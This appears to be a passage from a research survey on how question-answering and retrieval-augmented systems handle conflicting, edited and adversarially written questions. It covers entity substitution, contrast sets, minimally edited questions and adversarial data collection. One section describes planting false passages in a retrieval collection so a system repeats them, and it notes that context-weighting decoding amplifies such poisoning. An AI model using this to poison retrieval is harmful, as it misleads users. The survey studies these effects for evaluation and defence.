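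Longpre and colleagues argue that a model should follow the passage, because users can check an answer against the text it came from, and because a model that answers from memory will miss facts that change after its training. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) has the same goal, and the substituted entities are the correct answers in its training data.

The opposing argument is that users of an open-domain system want to know what is true. On this view, a system that repeats any false sentence it retrieves is unreliable, even if it is faithful to its sources. A substitution test can't settle this disagreement because its passages are always false, whereas in practice a passage that contradicts the model's memory may be more up to date. When the two conflict, a system that always follows the passage is right as often as the passages are, and a tester would have to measure that rate on real conflicts.

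Always relying on one source, whether the passage or the model's memory, would be a poor policy if some facts go out of date faster than others. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive for facts that change over time or are disputed. For changing facts, this is the opposite of what is needed, since a recent passage is most useful there.

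Sun and colleagues say that the task should determine whether a model relies on the passage or on other knowledge. A summary should follow the document, for example, while a fact-check should draw on other knowledge. This resolves many cases, but an ordinary question to a RAG system doesn't specify which to use. For that situation, they gave models two conflicting passages and expected them to present both answers. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible.

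Luo and colleagues want the system to tell the user about the conflict whichever answer it chooses. Only about a third of multiple-choice responses did so. For Gemini and the two open models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user, so some explanations left out a conflict that was in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate program on substituted passages to detect conflicts and decide when the reader should decline to answer. It scored 98.6% on new substitutions, but only 13.6% when the conflict came from different interpretations of a question and 28.6% when it came from old and new versions of Wikipedia. Half the examples in each test called for an answer, so a program that always answered should have scored 50% under ordinary accuracy. A question therefore probably counted as correct only if the program made the right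 decision on both versions of it. Even so, the gap between the scores suggests that the program learned to recognise substitutions more than conflicts.

Judge models can also make the scoring unreliable. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. The tested model repeated the advice, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was harmful. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem in question answering, where a judge has to accept a reference answer that contradicts its memory. A plain text match is safer for substituted answers, although it can miss a correct answer worded differently.

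### Deliberately planted passages

A false passage may be there because someone wants the system to repeat it. Tests of this threat take two forms. Some hand the false passage straight to the reader, which measures how easily the reader is misled. Others add it to the collection, so it has an effect only if the retriever finds it. For questions the system would otherwise answer correctly,

share lost = share for which the false passage reaches the reader × share of those that it turns wrong

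Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, a planted passage reaches the reader for a tenth of those, and half of those answers become wrong. Accuracy then falls by 4 percentage points, to 76%. In a test that always supplies the false passage, accuracy would fall to 40%. That drop describes the reader but greatly overstates the loss for the whole system. Average accuracy can also understate the harm, because an attacker who cares about only one question may succeed.

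How often the reader model adopts a substituted answer depends on the rank of the altered passages as well as their number. When Chen and colleagues altered a random quarter of the passages that contained the answer, the model's answer changed to the substitute for 8% of questions. When they altered the top-ranked quarter, it changed for about 30%.

True passages alongside the false ones offer some protection. Liu and colleagues applied entity substitution to web results for NQ questions. With one worked example in the prompt, the EM of Phi-3 Medium fell from 30.3% to 28.6% when a quarter of the results were altered, and to 25.9% when half were. The larger drop is a relative loss of about 14.5%, far less than the near-total failures caused by a single false sentence with no competing text. The models and questions differ between these experiments, so the size of the protection is uncertain.

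Substitution may also underestimate the danger of well-written falsehoods. When Luo and colleagues placed false documents in realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, and human experts might rank the documents differently.

### Giving the passage more weight during decoding

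Developers who want a reader to follow its passage can train it on substituted examples, but they can also change how it chooses its words. Sun and colleagues cite several such decoding methods. The best known is context-aware decoding, by Shi and colleagues. At every step, the model scores each possible next token twice, once with the passage in its input and once without it. The method combines the two scores:

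new score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets how strongly to favour the passage. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual. Increasing α raises the scores of tokens that the passage made more likely and lowers the scores of those the model would have produced without the passage.

Suppose "Germany" and "Taiwan" are the only possible answers. Without the passage, the model gives "Germany" a probability of 99% and "Taiwan" 1%. With the altered passage, it gives them 60% and 40%, so it still answers "Germany". At α = 1, each answer's new weight is the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without the passage. "Germany" gets 0.36 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.36 and "Taiwan" gets 0.16 ÷ 0.01 = 16, which makes the probability of "Taiwan" about 98%.

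The method needs no retraining, but it roughly doubles the computation for each token and requires access to the model's scores. It also has no way to check whether the passage is true, so it helps planted falsehoods replace the model's correct memories, just as it helps new facts replace outdated ones.

It can do harm even when the passage doesn't conflict with memory. If the probability of "Germany" were 95% with an unaltered passage and 99% from memory, setting α = 1 would lower the 95% to 78%.

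*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticises existing remedies more broadly for favouring either the passage or the memory and being unable to adapt to the case. The results of Jeripity Venkata suggest that, for models that follow instructions well, changing the prompt may achieve much the same as a decoding method. With either approach, the most extreme setting would score best on a substitution test alone. To choose α sensibly, a developer would also need questions on which the passage is wrong and the model's memory is right, and would have to compare the number of answers lost there with the number gained from newer or better passages.

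## Contrast sets: small edits that change the correct answer

Automatically swapping one name for another mostly tests whether a reader copies the right name. Contrast sets cover a wider range of edits because people usually write them by hand. Gardner and colleagues proposed them to compensate for systematic gaps, their term for the kinds of example a dataset lacks because of how people collected it.

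### Gaps in the test data

SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does, but often occur in contradictory pairs. A system can learn to treat "cat" as a sign of contradiction, and testing won't reveal this because the test set has the same pattern as the training set. In DROP, a reading comprehension dataset about numbers and the order of events, the most frequent answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the passage. Collecting more questions in the same way would reproduce these patterns.

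Nobody can fill every gap, so Gardner and colleagues examine the neighbourhood of individual test examples instead. In their definition, a decision boundary divides all possible inputs according to their correct answers. The local decision boundary around an example x covers only the inputs within a small distance ε of it:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is a similar input, y′ is its correct answer and d measures how far apart two inputs are. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the original answer. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d and leave experts to judge which inputs are similar but meaningfully different.

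An example comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?", and the answer is no. The edited question is whether he ever played in one, and the same paragraph shows that he did. A reader that responds only to the topic will give both questions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

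Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, since they know what the dataset should test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing, because the edits would then reflect that model's quirks, as can happen when people write questions to make a particular model fail. They describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets. An attack such as AddSent is designed to change the system's answer while the correct answer stays the same, whereas the edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, regardless of how any system responds.

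### Results for reading comprehension

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including four that test how well a reader uses a supplied passage. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, EM for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ, all as percentages.

| Dataset | What the questions require | Edits (sets) | Originals | Edits | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic, counting, order of events | 947 (623) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
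| Quoref | Working out who or what a pronoun refers to | 700 (415) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 (974) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes or no | 339 (70) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The readers, all built on language models from 2018 and 2019, lost at least 15 points on every dataset. The high consistency on BoolQ is surprising because its sets contain almost five edits each. If the reader's errors were independent, it would get only about one set in six completely right. So its errors must cluster, with many sets entirely right and others mostly wrong. That could happen if most edits of a question share the same new answer, so that a reader that misses one change also misses the others.

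Lower scores could also mean that the edited questions are harder or badly written. To check, members of the team answered at least 100 originals and one edit of each for four datasets. Different people wrote and answered the edits. On ROPES, the human score fell from 76.0 to 73.0, a much smaller drop than the model's. On Quoref, it fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so extra difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point loss there. The other two datasets in the check were IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, so there is no human comparison for DROP, which has the largest decline in the table.

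A breakdown of 100 DROP edits gives some indirect evidence:

| Edit | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversing part of the meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest" | 37 | 53.2 |
| Changing the order of events | 25 | 47.3 |

The reader did best on questions with added reasoning steps, though we'd expect those to lower its score the most if the edited questions were simply harder. Questions about the order of events often name two events and ask which came first, so 47.3 is about what guessing would give. The groups are small, but this pattern fits the original data, where a reader could do well by assuming that events happened in the order the passage mentions them.

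Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's answers don't match the correct ones near that example, but a pass doesn't show how the model would handle edits that nobody wrote. DROP has only about 1.5 edits per set, so a model could answer both the "shortest" and "longest" versions of a question correctly and still fail if someone changed the unit or the year. Any finite test has this limit, but people may read more into a contrast set because it looks like a check of understanding.

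### Edits by experts and by programs

Writing contrast sets took less work than building the datasets. The team spent about 16 hours on DROP, 16 on BoolQ, 35 on Quoref and 65 on ROPES, including checks. They estimate that one person could make 1,000 edits to many common datasets in about a week. Grammatical analysis was much slower, at 10 to 15 minutes per sentence.

Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could replace the experts who write contrast sets. To make an edit that changes the correct answer, a program usually has to work out the new answer, which means it can already do the task. *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) partly avoids this problem by editing the steps needed to reach the answer rather than the question itself.

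1. A language model breaks down the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" into three steps: find one founding date, find the other, and pick the earlier.
2. A rule changes the last step from picking the earlier date to subtracting one date from the other.
3. Another model turns the new steps into a question, "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"
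4. The program works out the new answer.

The last step, finding the new answer, sometimes requires no reading. If a question asks which of two singers is younger and the rule changes "younger" to "older", the new answer is the other singer. When no such shortcut exists, a reading comprehension model answers the new question's steps one at a time, and its wrong answers can end up in the test.

The method produced 61,231 edits for DROP and 8,488 for HotpotQA. Crowdworkers approved 85% of a sample of the DROP edits and 89% of a sample of the HotpotQA edits. But 92% of the DROP edits came from a single rule, which turns a numerical question into a yes/no comparison, so the automatic set is far larger than the expert one but much less varied than its size suggests. One edit from this rule, about whether Kadeem Jack's league had more than two teams at the start, began with "If" and was not a complete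 question. The workers approved 97% of the sampled DROP edits from this rule, but only 55% of those from the rule that changes the last step.

Geva and colleagues measured how much the faulty edits mattered by comparing scores on approved edits with scores on an unchecked sample with the same mix of rules. The table gives F1 for two readers from 2020:

| Reader and dataset | Ordinary questions | Approved edits | Unchecked edits |
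|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 65.9 | 57.3 |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 58.1 | 54.5 |

They concluded that testers can use the unchecked edits to measure robustness. This is reasonable for detecting a large drop, but faulty edits account for about a third of TASE's drop (8.6 of 26.2 points), which is too much for comparing two systems that perform similarly. TASE scored 60.4 on the expert DROP edits by Gardner and colleagues, close to its score on the approved automatic edits, but the two sets may still test different skills.

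Some automatic edits also change the kind of task. READER lost 80 to 90 points on yes/no questions that the program had made from HotpotQA, where fewer than 10% of questions have yes/no answers. Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges, so an unfamiliar format would be a flaw in the test. But on similar questions READER answered yes or no at least 92% of the time. It was giving the right type of answer, but the wrong one far more often than random guessing would. A reader would make this error if it answered "yes" both when asked whether two people are both opera composers and when asked whether neither of them is.

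Automatic edits save less labour than they first appear to. Geva and colleagues report a median of 31 seconds to check an edit, which they describe as about ten times faster than writing one by hand. But Gardner and colleagues report 16 hours for writing the DROP edits by hand, which is about one minute per edit, or three minutes if each of the three annotators spent 16 hours. Each automatic edit also needed three checks.

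Language models have made it easier to generate edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce sets of 3,000 examples each for SNLI, on the grounds that writing them by hand doesn't scale. In *FLUKE* (2025), a language model writes each edit and a person then checks whether the correct label has to change. A third approach is to search for contrasting examples that already exist. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembling 820 multiple-choice questions to test whether models pick answers from the options alone. They found that the 12 language models they tested did not rely on this shortcut when they could see both the question and the options.

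### When no passage comes with the question

Editing a reading comprehension passage can make it false. One ROPES edit changes a passage to say that gibberellins, plant hormones that promote growth, stop growth. An open-domain system that searched Wikipedia to answer the same question would find that they promote growth, and the tester would have to mark its true answer wrong.

An open-domain edit therefore has to change the question, and the new question must already have a true answer that differs from the original and that the tester can find. Many small edits fail these requirements. "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" can be changed to ask about the second person, but changing "the Moon" to "Mars" fails because no one has walked on Mars yet. Zhang and colleagues found that crowdworkers struggle to write these questions because they can't tell which edits will work without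 a lot of searching.

They solved this by generating many candidate questions and discarding the bad ones. They call the remaining questions minimally edited questions (MEQs). For example, one NQ training question is about the filming location of *Pet Sematary 2*, and the answer is "Coweta County, Georgia". Removing the "2" makes the question about the earlier film and changes the answer to "Maine".

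### Building the minimally edited questions

The candidates came from two sources. The first was InstructGPT (text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model from 2022). Zhang and colleagues gave it an NQ training question with its answer and some worked examples, asked it to write a similar question with a different answer, and collected ten outputs per question. The second was *AmbigQA* (2020), a dataset in which people had split ambiguous NQ questions into more specific ones. It contains 14,042 annotated questions, and more than half of those in its development and test sets have several question-answer pairs.

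Each candidate then had to pass five filters:

1. It must keep the original question word, such as "who" or "when". Zhang and colleagues also rejected it if the only word it added was "first", "last", "new", "next", "original" or "not", because InstructGPT often produced unanswerable questions by adding these.
2. It must differ from the original by one to three word edits.
3. The cosine similarity between the two questions must be at least 0.95, according to the question encoder of Contriever, the dense retriever used in several of the earlier tests.
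4. A RoBERTa classifier trained on pairs of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, must not label it a paraphrase of the original.
5. Its answer must be different. For AmbigQA, volunteers checked that the two answers were not different names for the same thing. For InstructGPT, this check was part of the answer annotation.

If several candidates for the same question survived, Zhang and colleagues kept the one that InstructGPT had produced most often.

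Oddly, the first filter allows changing "first person to walk on the Moon" to "second person" but rejects the reverse, because that edit would add only the word "first".

InstructGPT's own answers were not accurate enough to use as references. When Google displayed an answer box that matched InstructGPT's answer, Zhang and colleagues accepted the answer. Otherwise, a paid annotator judged whether the question was a good variation and looked up the answer. If the annotator's answer matched InstructGPT's, no second annotator was needed. In the remaining cases, two annotators had to agree, and questions they disagreed on were removed.

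This process produced 3,343 questions, 2,293 from InstructGPT (MEQ-GPT) and 1,050 from AmbigQA (MEQ-AmbigQA). The original questions all come from the NQ training set, so the tested systems had been trained on them but not necessarily on the edited versions. MEQ-GPT questions differ from their originals by 1.18 word edits on average, and MEQ-AmbigQA questions by 2.39. The table shows some of the edits in MEQ-GPT, with the original wording first, and the share of questions in which InstructGPT changed each kind of word.

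| Word changed | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 28.0% | Who wrote the music (lyrics) for the national anthem? | John Stafford Smith (Francis Scott Key) |
| Verb | 18.5% | When did Australia stop (start) using one cent coins? | 1992 (1966) |
| Number | 14.2% | Where did season 2 (3) of *Jersey Shore* take place? | Miami Beach (Seaside Heights) |
| Date | 6.6% | Who ruled the Holy Roman Empire in 1509 (1519)? | Maximilian I (Charles V) |
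| Preposition or conjunction | 2.9% | Where did the *Titanic* make its maiden voyage from (to)? | Southampton (New York) |

Even with these checks, some reference answers are incomplete. Maximilian I died in January 1519, so he ruled for part of that year too, and a system that keeps its original answer isn't entirely wrong. The question about *Pet Sematary* could also refer to the 2019 remake, which was filmed in Quebec. Removing a word from a specific question can make it ambiguous, and the annotators had no reason to list every valid answer once they had found one.

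The filters also use models to select questions, which Gardner and colleagues advise against. Zhang and colleagues required a Contriever similarity of at least 0.95, so they kept questions that this dense retriever could barely distinguish. DPR works in a similar way and may have difficulty with the same questions, so the test could be biased against it. BM25 doesn't have this disadvantage because it uses no question vectors. The paraphrase filter probably makes the test easier, because it removes pairs that a language model classifies as paraphrases, including some whose meanings differ.

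### How DPR and BM25 did

Zhang and colleagues trained DPR and Fusion-in-Decoder on NQ, then ran Fusion-in-Decoder on DPR's results and, separately, on BM25's. The table gives Recall@k and EM in per cent, and its DPR figures are for the smaller of their two DPR models.

| Retriever and score | NQ test | MEQ-AmbigQA | MEQ-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, Recall@5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| DPR, Recall@20 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
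| DPR, EM with 5 passages | 43.2 | 19.7 | 25.8 |
| DPR, EM with 20 passages | 49.1 | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| BM25, Recall@5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| BM25, Recall@20 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 61.7 |
| BM25, EM with 5 passages | 28.4 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| BM25, EM with 20 passages | 37.3 | 18.1 | 25.8 |

With five DPR passages, the system correctly answered 63% of NQ training questions, 43.2% of test questions, 19.7% of MEQ-AmbigQA questions and 25.8% of MEQ-GPT questions. A larger DPR did no better on the two MEQ sets, with 19.2% and 24.6%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the edited questions but not contrast consistency. A set counts as consistent only if the system answers its edited question correctly, so consistency on MEQ-GPT with five passages could be at most 25.8%.

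These scores may even slightly overstate DPR's performance. Zhang and colleagues had no separate development set of MEQs, so they chose the version of each model that ranked passages best on the MEQ sets themselves.

They attribute the low scores to DPR's training, which never compares one question with another. A question about *Pet Sematary* gets nearly the same vector as the training question about *Pet Sematary 2*, so DPR retrieves passages about the wrong film. The passage overlap of about 70% is for the top five results, so three or four of the five passages were typically the same. Some overlap is harmless, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that reducing it didn't always improve performance.

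### Does the retriever explain the errors?

The retrieval results partly support this explanation. From NQ to MEQ-GPT, DPR's Recall@5 fell by 12.7 points, but BM25's fell by only 2.6. BM25 wasn't trained on the original questions, so its recall should also have fallen more if passages for the edited questions were harder to find. DPR's larger loss therefore suggests that it failed to distinguish the edited questions from the originals, although the Contriever filter may have contributed.

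Another test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had DPR rank 50 candidate passages per question, only one of which was correct. The correct passage ranked 2.36 on average for NQ test questions, but 5.44 for MEQ-GPT and 5.09 for MEQ-AmbigQA. Thirty of the wrong passages were BM25's top results that didn't contain the answer. For an edited question, these probably include text about the original question.

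MEQ-AmbigQA gives weaker support. Recall@20 fell by 15.6 points for DPR and 15.7 for BM25, so a weakness specific to DPR can't explain that drop. These questions may just be harder. Within the top five results, however, recall fell by 20.0 points for DPR and 11.1 for BM25, so DPR may have retrieved the useful passages but ranked them too low.

Retrieval explains much less of the loss in final answers. On MEQ-GPT, BM25's Recall@20 was almost as high as on NQ (61.7% compared with 64.5%), yet EM with those passages fell from 37.3% to 25.8%. Dividing EM by Recall@20 gives a rough measure of how often an available answer became a correct one:

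| Retriever | NQ test | MEQ-AmbigQA | MEQ-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| BM25 | 58% | 37% | 42% |

The rate fell by about the same amount for both retrievers. If it had stayed at 60% for DPR, the system would have scored about 44% on MEQ-GPT instead of 29.3%. By this estimate, lower recall accounts for about a quarter of the 19.8-point drop with 20 passages and a little under half of the drop with five. These shares are approximate because a reader can also answer from memory when the passages lack the answer.

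Another possible cause is that the reader had memorised the original questions. Fusion-in-Decoder was also trained on NQ, and may have answered "Coweta County" because it had learned that answer for an almost identical question. The retrieved passages could also have misled it. A passage about the sequel is closely related to a question about the first film, and earlier tests found such passages far more harmful than unrelated ones. The reader would be overstable in both cases, but DPR would have contributed only to the second problem, and only in part.

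Incomplete reference answers are another possible cause. NQ test questions have an average of 1.79 accepted answers, compared with 1.18 for MEQ-GPT. Missing alternatives lower EM more than recall, since a passage only has to contain an accepted answer somewhere, while the reader has to produce one exactly. But this can't be the main reason for all the differences, because MEQ-AmbigQA has more accepted answers (1.47) than MEQ-GPT and lower scores.

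Recall could be misleading, since a passage counts as useful if it contains the reference answer anywhere. If the answer is "37", a passage may contain that number for an unrelated reason, which would make it look as if the retriever had succeeded and the reader had failed. For some of the MEQs, Zhang and colleagues had people check that a passage supported the answer, but they used those passages only in the ranking test.

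The comparison with NQ also exaggerates the difficulty of the edits because many NQ test questions repeat training questions. In the overlap analysis by Lewis and colleagues, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4% on all test questions and 71.3% on repeats. If about 32.5% were repeats, it must have scored about 42% on the rest. That system read 100 passages instead of 20, but the calculation suggests that repeats raise the NQ score by nearly ten points. If few MEQs repeat a training question, the repeats in NQ could explain up to half of the gap between NQ and MEQ-GPT. The score on MEQ-GPT would still be about ten points below the score on new NQ questions.

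To help separate these causes, a tester could count how many of the wrong answers to edited questions are the correct answers to the original questions. Answering "Coweta County" for the first *Pet Sematary* film would suggest overstability, while "California" would suggest that the system didn't know or couldn't find the answer. Giving the reader only a checked passage for each edited question would then show how much of the overstability comes from the reader.

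### Contrast tests on newer models

Researchers have applied the same idea to newer retrievers, though mainly to test how they handle negation. *NevIR* (2023) has 1,383 test pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". The documents come from an earlier dataset in which people had edited natural paragraphs, and crowdworkers wrote a question to match each version. A retriever passes only if it ranks the right document higher for both questions.

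Random ranking passes 25% of pairs, and most of the original systems did no better. A retriever can do worse than random if it ignores the negation, because it then ranks the same document first for both questions, gets one right and one wrong, and fails the pair. This is the same error as answering "Neil Armstrong" whether the question is about the first or the second person on the Moon.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The best results came from language models that read the question together with a list of documents and put the documents in order. This group included GPT-4o and o3-mini. They did about 20% better than earlier approaches, but still worse than people. Newer retrievers that turn each text into a single vector, as DPR does, had also improved. However, on NevIR and a second dataset of questions that exclude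 something ("What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"), only systems that read the question and documents together did reasonably well on both.

For open-domain question answering, this suggests using a reranker to handle distinctions that the retriever misses. That should work when the retriever returns both versions of a document, which is likely if they differ by one word. The reranker can't help if the retriever returns only passages about the wrong film. NevIR doesn't test for this failure because it supplies just two documents. Van den Elsen and colleagues also note that success on NevIR's pairs did not correlate with ordinary ranking scores. *Preference Is Not Position* (October 2026) still uses the test to evaluate rerankers.

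Larger vector-based retrievers still have trouble with details. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on short queries and passages. The models sometimes missed passages that contained the query's exact words, even though BM25 found them. BM25 also did better on queries about particular entities. The tests did not use contrast sets, so they don't measure how often such a retriever would confuse a film with its sequel.

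A test of language models as readers found less severe problems. For *MemoReason* (2026), the testers paired questions about real facts with ten fictitious versions each. They measured how often a model that answered the factual version correctly got a fictitious one wrong, which is 100% minus the pairwise consistency defined earlier. They also measured the reverse, which shows how much of the inconsistency has nothing to do with moving away from real facts. The table gives both rates in per cent:

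| Model | Factual right, fictitious wrong | Fictitious right, factual wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 16.9 | 11.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The first rate was higher for all nine models in the study, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance for all but two, one of which was Gemma-4 26B. If the testers had measured only one direction, most of the changes between right and wrong would therefore have looked like a failure to follow the edit. The models received the fictitious facts as text, so these results, like those for DROP and Quoref, don't include retrieval errors.

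### When the questions are in the training data

Contrast sets can help detect whether a model has memorised a test. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why, using mathematics problems. A model that has memorised the answer to a problem will tend to repeat it after an edit that changes the meaning, and may fail after a paraphrase that doesn't. A model that works out the answer should change it after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase. Results on factual questions are harder to interpret, because a model has to remember facts to answer without retrieval. It may also know where one film was shot but not another, so a wrong answer to the edited question is evidence of memorised questions only if it matches the original answer.

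This method works if only the originals have leaked. Meta estimated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that 52% of NQ's evaluation data was contaminated, but found virtually no effect on performance. For BoolQ, it estimated 96% contamination and a performance gain of about four points. The contamination estimates count sequences of eight tokens that also occur in the training data. BoolQ includes Wikipedia paragraphs, which are likely to be in any large web corpus, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the questions and their answers leaked.

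Other results on the same datasets are mixed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also flagged BoolQ and SQuAD as highly contaminated, yet its model did slightly better on the examples that were not heavily contaminated. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists SuperGLUE, a collection that includes BoolQ, among the evaluation sets that researchers found in pretraining data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a test question online doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

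However, leaked tests can raise scores considerably, as *Gaperon* (2025) found by deliberately adding benchmark test sets late in the training of a family of French and English language models. The weak effects in other models may therefore depend on how often and how late in training the questions appeared.

All these measurements concern the original datasets, not the contrast sets made from them. Gardner and colleagues put their edits online in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues released theirs in 2023. A model trained on both versions of a question could give both answers from memory and get a perfect consistency score. It would be safer to test current models on new edits that are kept private. Each edit takes a few minutes to write, so this is feasible for several hundred questions.

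## Questions written by people to make a model fail

In adversarial data collection, people try to write questions that make a model fail, and they see its answers as they work, whereas Gardner and colleagues advised the writers of contrast sets not to look at a model's answers. Researchers then use the adversarial questions for testing, training or both. These questions are usually new, not edits of existing ones, so a tester has no originals to pair them with and can't calculate contrast consistency.

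Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used the following procedure for reading comprehension:

1. A crowdworker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question.
3. A program calculates the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again. "New York City" therefore counts as correct when the worker highlighted "New York".
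4. If the model loses, the program keeps the question.
5. For the development and test sets, three other people try to answer the question, which stays in only if at least one of them gives the worker's answer.

The last step is needed because a model also "fails" when a question makes no sense or the worker highlighted the wrong words.

Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. They collected 12,000 questions against each model, or 36,000 in total, and set aside 1,000 per model for development and another 1,000 for testing.

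| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Questions other people could answer | Human F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

Stronger models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were also harder for people. The writers relied much less on the passage's wording than SQuAD's writers had. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The instructions also told the writers to avoid words from the passage, so writing against a model may not explain the whole difference.

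### What a retrained copy gets right

The model in the loop scores 0% exact match (EM) on the questions written to fool it, because the procedure discards any question it answers correctly. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a different random seed, the new copies scored 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa) on those questions. About one in six of the questions that fooled the original RoBERTa therefore did so partly by chance.

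It is unfair to rank the model in the loop against other models on questions written to make it fail. Even retrained versions may be at a disadvantage. After training on SQuAD and all the new questions, BERT did better than RoBERTa on the test written against RoBERTa (54.2 F1 against 52.7), while RoBERTa did better on the test written against BERT (65.1 against 62.2). Bartolo and colleagues suggest having people write questions against several models at once, so that the questions depend less on one model's weaknesses.

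### Training on the questions

To find out what models learn from such questions, Bartolo and colleagues trained models on one set and tested them on the others. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores. Each training set has 10,000 questions, and the SQuAD questions come from the same passages as the new ones.

| Training questions | SQuAD | NQ | DROP | BiDAF-made | BERT-made | RoBERTa-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
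| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF-made | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT-made | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa-made | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised its score to 39.9 on test questions written against RoBERTa itself. Training on questions written against RoBERTa raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. Bartolo and colleagues describe the test questions as ones RoBERTa can't answer when trained on SQuAD, but the fair baseline is 22.1, so the questions written against BiDAF added about 18 points. Adversarial questions can thus remain useful for training after the model they targeted is obsolete.

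The benefit depended on the model being trained. After training on questions people wrote to make it fail, BiDAF scored 11.6 F1 on test questions of the same kind, lower than the 15.7 it scored after training on SQuAD.

Scores on ordinary SQuAD questions fell as the model in the loop became stronger, from 80.0 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF to 72.1 after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Scores on NQ declined similarly, although training on the BiDAF questions gave better results there than training on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that writers move further from ordinary questions when the model is stronger.

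Faulty questions could also contribute, since the answerability check removed questions only from the development and test sets. Suppose 5% of the questions people write have a wrong answer attached. A model will fail nearly all of these, whatever its ability. If it also fails 40% of the sound questions, about 12% of the questions it fails will be faulty. If a stronger model fails only 10% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to about 34%. The real increase was probably smaller, since the share of questions that other people couldn't answer rose only from 12% with BiDAF to 17% with RoBERTa. Some of those questions were valid but difficult, and Bartolo and colleagues removed all the work of the least reliable writers.

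Mixing the new questions with ordinary ones avoided the decline on SQuAD. When RoBERTa trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions plus 10,000 that people had written to make it fail, its F1 on test questions written the same way rose from 26.7 to 45.9, and its score on SQuAD stayed at about 86. The experiment didn't compare this with adding 10,000 ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversarial method.

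### A randomised comparison

The SQuAD questions and the new questions came from different workers, who followed different instructions. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed this difference by assigning writers to three groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. The 741 writers produced over 150,000 questions, about 50,000 per group, on the same 10,000 passages. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article used in NQ.

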